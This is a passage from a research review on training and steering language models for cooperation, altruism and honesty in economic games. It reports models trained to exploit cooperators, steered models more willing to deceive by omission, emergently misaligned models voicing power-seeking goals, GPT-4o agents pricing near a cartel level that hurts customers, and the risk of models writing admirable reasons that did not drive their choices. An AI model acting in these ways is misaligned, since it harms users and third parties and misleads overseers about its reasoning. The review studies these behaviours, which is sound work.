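| Cooperate first, then copy the other player's move | 1.25 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| Always cooperate | 0.92 | 3.00 | 1.96 |

The self-interested player always defects. The moral player cooperates when it moves first or when the other player has just cooperated, but not when the other player has defected. If κ were below about 0.4, the moral player would do better by defecting even after the other player had cooperated.

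For each version, the researchers generated 400 games with different payoffs, wrote out the calculation and best strategy for each game, and trained GPT-4o to imitate these answers. In 320 of the games, the best strategy differed from what an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality would do, so that the model could not learn one of those simpler rules instead.

The printed template for the moral version seems to contain an error. Following it literally would mean cooperating even after a defection in the game above. The trained model did so only 6 percent of the time, so the error is probably in the paper rather than the training data.

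### Play before and after training

Lu and colleagues tested each model 50 times on six sets of payoffs in each of three games. One was the trust game, in which one player can invest points with a second player. The invested points grow, and the second player may return some or keep everything. The percentages for people come from an earlier experiment with the same payoffs.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
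|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust game: invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: returns points | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

Training for self-interest most clearly changed how GPT-4o replied to cooperation. The original model returned it almost every time, and the trained version never did. When the researchers only prompted GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still returned cooperation in nearly every session.

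The moral training could hardly increase sharing, because GPT-4o already cooperated nearly every time, but it added some sensitivity to payoffs. In one of the six prisoner's dilemmas, two cooperators get 45 points each, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 10. Two players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 50 points, more than they would get by cooperating. In that game, the formula makes defecting against a cooperator the moral choice, and the moral version reciprocated cooperation in only 32 percent of sessions, compared with every session in the other five games. The formula rewards strategies that would work well if everyone used them, which often, but not always, means sharing.

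In the ultimatum game, the self-interested version rejected an unequal offer in all 50 sessions, although accepting would have given it 15 points and rejecting left it with 10. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had no such training, accepted every unequal offer. The moral version also rejected about half of the unequal offers, although Lu and colleagues explain that a player with this kind of morality would accept any offer. Training on the prisoner's dilemma changed behaviour in the ultimatum game, but not as either formula predicts.

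### Beliefs that match actions

In every game, the models also predicted what other players would do. GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 percent of the time but expected only 67 percent of others to do so. The moral version's actions and predictions were closer, at 89 and 80 percent. The self-interested version never returned cooperation and expected half of the others to return it.

A player can be consistent and still expect others to act differently, so a better test is whether its action is the best one given its beliefs. The self-interested version failed this test whenever it moved first in the prisoner's dilemma. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it expected about half of the others to cooperate whatever it did. By its own estimates, cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50, yet it always cooperated. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training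 data contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice. If so, the model learned part of its behaviour as a fixed habit.

They also estimated κ from the models' choices. It rose from 0.05 in GPT-4o to 0.41 in the moral version, fairly close to the 0.5 used in training. But it also rose to 0.17 in the self-interested version, where it should have been zero.

### Cars and prices

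Two further tests involved decisions unlike the training games. In the first, the models rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The self-interested version's average rating was 87.5 when the passenger was a coworker and 20 when it was a family member. The moral version gave about 66 in both cases, and GPT-4o gave 71 for a coworker and 66 for a family member.

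Lu and colleagues consider the drop from 87.5 to 20 consistent with self-interest, but a purely self-interested buyer should reject the car in both scenarios, because the buyer is on board and would die in both. When a family member was on board, the self-interested version also gave a rating of zero to a car that would protect the passengers. Its ratings changed with the relationship between the passengers, although the training games contained nothing about such relationships.

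In the second test, two copies of a model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. At a price of 1.47, neither firm can earn more by changing its price alone. At 1.93, their joint profit is highest and customers do worst. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged experiments and mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. The average prices at the end were:

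| Model | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

GPT-4o, which cooperated readily in the games, came closest to a price-fixing cartel. Cooperation between two agents can therefore harm a third party, in this case the customers.

The moral version's low prices are good for customers, but they don't follow from its formula. Two firms that consider what would happen if both charged the same price will find that they earn more at 1.93. With κ = 0.5, the study's demand equation gives a price of about 1.71 for two such firms in a single round. The moral version charged less than that under both prompts, and less than the competitive price under one of them. Perhaps it had learned a broader idea of decent behaviour that includes customers, as the persona account would predict.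 With only three runs for each combination of model and prompt, the result could also be partly chance.

### Rewarding moral play

Lu and colleagues built on a 2024 experiment in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used RL instead of imitation. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and received a moral reward in place of human feedback. The researchers based the rewards on deontological ethics, which concerns the action itself, and utilitarian ethics, which concerns its consequences.

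Maximising the players' total payoff and following a duty not to betray a cooperator can lead to different moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation produces 6 points in total, one-sided defection 5, and mutual defection 2. Cooperating raises the total whatever the other player does, so a model that maximises the total should cooperate even with someone who always defects. A model that follows only the duty could defect in return.

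*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) defines the action-based reward as the points from the game plus α times a moral judgment of the move, with α set at 0.5. In a single round of the example above, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). Because α halves the judgment, it would have to deduct more than 4 points before cooperating scored higher. With a weaker penalty, the model would learn to keep defecting.

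The same study also tries a reward in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the model's moral reasoning instead of its move. This raises a question of honesty, because a model could learn to write admirable reasons for a choice it makes on other grounds. One grading criterion is whether the reasoning supports the action, but reasons can support an action without having led to it. The researchers have not checked the grader against human moral judgments.

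An and Du (2026, *MoralReason*) accept that Tennant and colleagues' model applied its moral framework to other games. But they argue that those games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to show that the model had learned a general principle. A model that has learned to cooperate in one payoff matrix could do well in a similar one without any wider tendency to share.

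An and Du therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on moral dilemmas written in ordinary language. Their dataset has 680 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics points of view and chose an action for each. They used RL to reward Qwen3-4B for both its choice and its reasoning, then tested it on dilemmas it had not seen.

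The model's alignment score rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after deontological training. An and Du calculate how often the model's choices match each of three frameworks, then apply a softmax function, which turns the match rates into shares that add up to 1. This can greatly enlarge small differences, so the score can rise much more than the share of matching choices. If a model matched one framework 60 percent of the time and the other two 50 percent, a softmax with a temperature of 0.05 would give the leading framework a score of 0.79.

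Their criticism of Tennant and colleagues also partly applies to their own test. The new dilemmas come from the same dataset as the training dilemmas and have the same two-option format. They are more varied than a payoff matrix, but success on them is still only limited evidence of how an agent would treat a shared account.

### From games to unrelated tasks

The best answer so far to this criticism comes from *Pedagogical Games*, a study in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on games described in numbers, with no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments with quite different content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues found similar generalisation after rewarding good traits in conversation, but the training task in *Pedagogical Games* was much narrower.

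Training on repeated public goods games produced the effect, but only when the games' complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not produce it, possibly because a player in a pair can do well by copying its partner, whereas a player in a group has to consider people it can't respond to individually. Lu and colleagues did find that training on a two-player game changed unrelated decisions, though not always for the better.

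Rewarding a group's success does not reliably make a model more generous. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model with RL on a collective reward and tested it in public goods games at several points in training. The model's average contribution rose from 49 percent of its endowment at step 50 to 81 percent at step 100, fell to 31 percent at step 150, and recovered to about 51 percent by step 200. Comparing only steps 50 and 200 would suggest that the training had no effect on giving.

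The model started each game generously at every stage of training. But from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71 percent of the runs, compared with 23 percent at step 100. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout, so a test with punishment would not have revealed the collapse.

Higher contributions aren't always better, either. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes a game in which the group needs a fixed total and anything above it is wasted. Groups that reached the total more often could also waste more. In a common-pool game, the base version of Qwen3-4B never achieved the group's goal, while versions optimised for a social objective did so at high rates. Those versions may have become more willing to cooperate, better at working out what the group needed, or both.

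### Honesty and helpfulness before and after

Lu and colleagues checked whether their training had side effects, which makes their study more useful here than most. The fine-tuned model scored 0.37 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPT-4o scored 0.36, but this measures accuracy rather than honesty. The fine-tuned model also fully answered 96 percent of 500 harmless requests that contain alarming words, up from 92 percent. That is one small part of helpfulness, and they did not test ordinary tasks or instruction following.

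Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) changed much more. The safety score rose from 0.22 to 0.84 on a sample of 100 harmful requests. The paper doesn't specify whether the tested model was the self-interested or the moral version. If it was the moral one, training in fair play may have improved the model's character more generally, but if it was the self-interested one, training a model to exploit cooperators also made it safer, which would be hard to explain with the persona account. There was also no control model trained on 400 worked calculations about something else, so practice in careful reasoning alone might have had the same effect.

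The study therefore shows that training can at least reduce how much a model shares, but not that it can do so without also changing the model's helpfulness or honesty. The earlier work by Tennant and colleagues and *MoralReason* have the same limit, because they mainly measure moves in games and choices in dilemmas. A score for matching a moral framework does not measure whether a model tells the truth about its reasons or helps with an ordinary request. No published study appears to train a model to share a common resource and then report how its honesty changed.

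*You Only Align Once* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to cooperate and placed copies of it among unmodified agents in a public goods game. The unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no trained copies to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four.

The training did not measurably reduce the model's average ability. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the original and fine-tuned models differed by one correct answer. Each solved 83 of 164 programming problems, but the fine-tuned model solved 13 that the original had failed, and vice versa. An honesty score could likewise stay the same if a model stopped lying in some situations and started lying in as many others.

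## Steering honesty and altruism inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen set of numbers to its activations as it writes, while its weights stay the same. If steering a model towards altruism made it share more without changing its honesty, altruism and honesty would be separable, at least inside that model.

### Finding a direction and pushing along it

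*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find such directions for traits like sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented facts). *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applies the same approach to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

They started with 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. For each one they collected answers under five instructions to put others first and five to put oneself first. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each answer was, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which both instructions had worked. They then ran the answers through Qwen, averaged its activations over each answer at layer 20 of 28, and took the mean difference:

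*x* = average of (altruistic activations − selfish activations).

Whatever the two sets of answers have in common, such as topic and grammar, largely cancels out. If activations had only three numbers, averages of (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3) would give *x* = (3, 0, −1). To steer the model, the researchers replace each activation *a* at that layer with

*a* + β*x*,

where a positive β pushes towards altruism and a negative β pushes away from it. At β = 1 the model receives the full average difference between altruistic and selfish answers. Its text became less coherent at larger values, so Sun and Zhang mostly kept β between −3 and 3.

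### When two directions overlap

A model's reading on a trait is the dot product of its activation with the trait's direction, after the direction is scaled to length 1. The cosine between two directions measures how far they overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Let *u* be an altruism direction and *v* an honesty direction, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.3. Pushing five units along *u* changes the honesty reading to

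(*a* + 5*u*) · *v* = *a* · *v* + 5 × 0.3 = *a* · *v* + 1.5.

Steering five units along the altruism direction *u* also raises the honesty reading by 1.5. Researchers can prevent this by steering along *u* − 0.3*v*, which is perpendicular to the honesty direction *v*. If this new direction is rescaled to length 1, steering five units along it raises the altruism reading by about 4.8 and leaves the honesty reading unchanged.

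Even so, the model's honesty might change, because later layers combine the activations in nonlinear ways. Suppose a component in a later layer makes the model more honest only when the two readings add up to more than 6. With an honesty reading of 4 and an altruism reading of 0, the component has no effect. Adding 5 to the altruism reading brings the sum to 9, so the model becomes more honest even though its honesty reading is still 4.

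Steering one trait can also change another less than the overlap between their directions suggests. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless", but steering nervousness changed carelessness only 18 percent as much as it changed nervousness.

Researchers disagree about whether making the directions for different personality traits perpendicular helps with steering. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports independent control of five traits after making their directions nearly perpendicular, but does not test the method on models with 70 billion parameters or more. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the directions to be perpendicular made steering much weaker. The directions in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) were already nearly perpendicular,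 yet their effects depended strongly on context. A safer test of whether traits vary separately is to steer one and measure the model's behaviour on the others.

### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang tested the altruism vector in the dictator, trust and ultimatum games, a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player fishing game, and an "apology" game in which the model decides how much to pay someone it caused to lose $100.

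In the dictator game, Qwen gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and $55 at β = 3. Its offers in the ultimatum and apology games also rose, and it cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Steering away from altruism had a weaker effect. Giving decreased slightly as far as β = −2, but beyond that the dictator and ultimatum offers rose again. Altruism and selfishness may therefore lie along different directions, although the loss of coherence at strong settings could also have distorted the choices.

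The fishing game is the most similar of the six games to the software firm's shared account, because the stock collapses if the two players together take more than 100 fish. Sun and Zhang report that the model's answers in this game sounded more altruistic to the judge, but they don't report how many fish the model took.

The model's explanations changed along with its choices. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at β = −3 and almost never at β = 3, while "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1 times per answer. The two did not always change by the same amount. In the apology game, the judge's altruism rating tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, but the payment rose by only half.

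A similar vector for forgiveness produced a larger mismatch. When the model had to decide how much to invest with a partner who had previously kept everything, stronger steering made its answers sound more forgiving but made it send less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps and suggested sending around $30. That explanation fits the choice, so the model was not misrepresenting what it did. But a researcher who relied on the judge's rating would have wrongly expected the model to send more money.

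Sun and Zhang built another vector from answers that were optimistic or pessimistic about other people's generosity, and asked the model to predict what the other player would give. This expectations vector moved the predictions more than the altruism vector did, so the model's own generosity and its expectations of others seem partly separate. The self-interested GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained showed a similar split. A double dissociation would also require the altruism vector to move the model's own giving more than the expectations vector does, but Sun and Zhang compared the vectors only on predictions.

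### A generosity direction in a second model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a comparable direction in Llama-3.1-8B, as reported in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They used dictator game prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and analysed the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

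The resulting vector changed behaviour in games the researchers had not used to build it. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4 percent of its points without steering, 43.2 percent when steered towards generosity and 2.8 percent when steered away from it. Contributions to a public good changed in the same directions. Answers to three short reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the vector was not just making the model write larger numbers.

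In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers and the smallest offer it would accept. A more generous responder should be willing to accept less, so "generosity" does not seem quite the right name for the shift. A preference for equal splits explains both changes, as well as why positive steering moved dictator offers towards one half. Zhang and colleagues describe the shift as generous or "fairness-oriented".

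These results are better evidence for a common disposition to share than the comparisons of released models in economic games are. But neither steering study tested honesty, and three puzzles provide very little evidence about helpfulness.

### Exploitation and deception

*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) tested selfishness and dishonesty together. Berg and Lulla looked for features in Llama-3.3-70B that distinguished a manipulative character from a kind one, and amplified the three with the clearest difference. The model then rated how likely it was to act in certain ways in 12 short scenarios, on a scale where 5 was the most antisocial.

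Its average rating rose from 1.38 to 2.15. The ratings for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. The ratings for two deception scenarios, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer, stayed at 1. The researchers conclude that exploitation and deception may rely on separate processes in the model.

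The researchers also ran a game in which the model sends a true or false message to another player. Steering did not change the model's answers, but the game probably could not have detected a change in honesty. A prompt telling the model to be "deeply Machiavellian" did not change its answers either, and the model kept recommending option B when the researchers swapped the payoffs.

The two deception scenarios were more sensitive. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the average over all 12 scenarios was 4.83, or 58 out of 60 points, so each deception scenario must have scored at least 3. The model would therefore choose deception under enough pressure, but steering raised exploitation without making it do so. However, steering pushed the model much less than the prompt did, and a single antisocial tendency could produce the same pattern if people-pleasing habits or safety training made lying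 the last behavior to change.

The label "deception" also leaves out some dishonest behaviour. The steered model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding persist (from 2.0 to 3.6), which Berg and Lulla count as exploitation. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, it came to accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Both choices mislead people by omission, so the model became less honest even though its ratings on two scenarios stayed the same.

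### Restoring honesty to a misaligned model

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a bad model. They found an honesty direction in the original Llama-3.3-70B using 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The two prompts in each pair differed only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

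They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They steered this fine-tuned model along the honesty direction taken from the original model. Their two main methods change activations only at tokens whose honesty reading falls below a boundary. One moves those readings to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the boundary.

| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty score | Misaligned answers |
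|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Same, steered to a target | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Same, steered by reflection | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model both less honest and more misaligned, as expected if a single factor for good character controlled both scores. Steering then made the model more honest than the original. With a single factor, it should also have become at least as well aligned as the original, but almost a quarter of its answers were still misaligned.

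The dissociation is only partial because steering to a target also removed about two fifths of the misaligned answers. Some of the misaligned answers were probably dishonest, such as advice that presents a reckless investment as safe. Others may have been honest, such as an openly stated goal of gaining power over people, and there is no reason to expect honesty steering to prevent those. Separate scores for each kind of misbehaviour would show which kinds remained after steering.

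Part of the measured gain in honesty may come from lost knowledge, because MASK cannot detect when a model contradicts a belief that the model no longer holds consistently. Steering to a target lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.2 to 65.8. Reflection lowered that score by only about three points and still raised honesty well above the original level, so lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

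Herbster and colleagues infer that harmful fine-tuning does not rotate the honesty direction, because the old vector still worked afterward. But a moderate rotation would be hard to detect this way. If the cosine between the old and new directions were 0.8, steering with the old vector would still move the model's activations 80 percent as far along the new direction.

### What honesty steering does to helpfulness

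With reflection, the original model's MASK score rose from 53.6 percent (in a separate run from the one above) to 75.5 percent. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades answers to ordinary requests over several turns, stayed close to the unsteered level. That may be because reflection leaves alone any token already on the honest side of the boundary, and so did very little during ordinary requests. When the researchers pushed every token equally, the model did worse on MT-Bench and lost about 13 points on MMLU. Developers can therefore avoid much of this loss by steering selectively, but the honesty direction may still affect usefulness.

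Honesty made the model less useful for tasks that require deception. In the game Among Us, two hidden impostors have to deceive the rest of the crew. When the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, their win rate fell from 51 percent to 5 percent with steering to a target and to 20 percent with reflection. Herbster and colleagues attribute the drop to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduced capability. That is reasonable for reflection, but steering to a target had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so those impostors may have lost partly because they were less capable.

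### Attention heads in three misaligned models

Emergent misalignment can start from quite different training topics. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) investigates whether the same parts of the network produce it each time. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and examined their attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

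For each model, they found a misalignment direction by contrasting bad answers with good ones. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the original's activations moved along that direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five of 368 for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one head doing so would be about one in a thousand.

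To see whether the heads affected behaviour, the researchers restored each model's top five to their original outputs while it answered nine prompts, 16 times each:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

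The answers remained coherent. The three shared heads were partly interchangeable between misaligned models. Moving their outputs from one model to another recovered between 59 and 119 percent of the heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred bad answers to good ones.

This gives the persona account some support, because training on different topics seems to have worked partly through the same components. Yet all three datasets consist of harmful advice, so the heads could be involved in giving bad advice in general rather than in a bad character. All three models were also fine-tuned from the same model, and any fine-tuning of it might work through these heads. When Haseeb and Tahir restored the medical model's five heads in a model trained on harmless medical advice, its preference for good answers barely changed. Ranking the harmless-advice model's own heads would be a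 more direct check.

The study uses one overall score for misalignment, so it cannot show whether the heads affect lying and selfishness equally. Researchers could find out by restoring the heads and then running an honesty test and a dictator game.

### Honesty, helpfulness and altruism in one model

No published study appears to measure the overlap between honesty, helpfulness and altruism directions in a single model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) gives the closest figures, for six moral concepts in a one-billion-parameter model. The directions for care and fairness had a cosine similarity of 0.26, about the average for all the pairs. The average for comparable non-moral concepts was 0.013, roughly what unrelated directions would give. Care and fairness overlap in that model, but they are not the same as helpfulness and sharing. A direction that identifies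 a concept in text may also have little to do with how the model acts.

Llama-3.3-70B would be a convenient model to start with, because researchers have already found both an honesty direction and exploitation features in it. They could compute the cosine similarity between the honesty direction and each exploitation feature if they extracted both at the same layer. The altruism vectors from Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B can't be used in this comparison, because the dimensions of one model's activations don't correspond to those of another's.

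The examples used to find the directions could create an overlap by themselves. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy and found hardly any training examples that were warm without being sycophantic, even after making the two directions perpendicular. Its authors suspect that some examples written to show one trait also showed the other. Herbster and colleagues' honesty scenarios have a similar problem. The honest reply about the code review is also the helpful one, so the honesty direction probably contains some helpfulness. Adding examples like the mushroom guide's true but misleading sentences could reduce this overlap.

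### From steering to training

If steering changes one disposition but not another, the model can have the first without the second. Training might still change both, because it adjusts weights throughout the network and a reward may favour several traits at once. Conversely, an imprecise steering vector might change honesty and generosity together when a well-chosen reward would have changed only one.

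Earlier training also limits what steering can reveal. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two open models towards 53 traits and found that the largest effects were mostly departures from the models' trained defaults. In one model, steering strongly increased exaggeration and rudeness but slightly reduced respectfulness, which was already a default. A researcher who steers a well-trained assistant towards honesty may likewise see almost no change because there is little room to increase it.

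The experiments on misaligned models are more relevant to the effects of training because they start with a change that fine-tuning produced. But raising honesty by steering does not show how fine-tuning lowered it, since the honesty vector could be compensating for changes elsewhere in the network.
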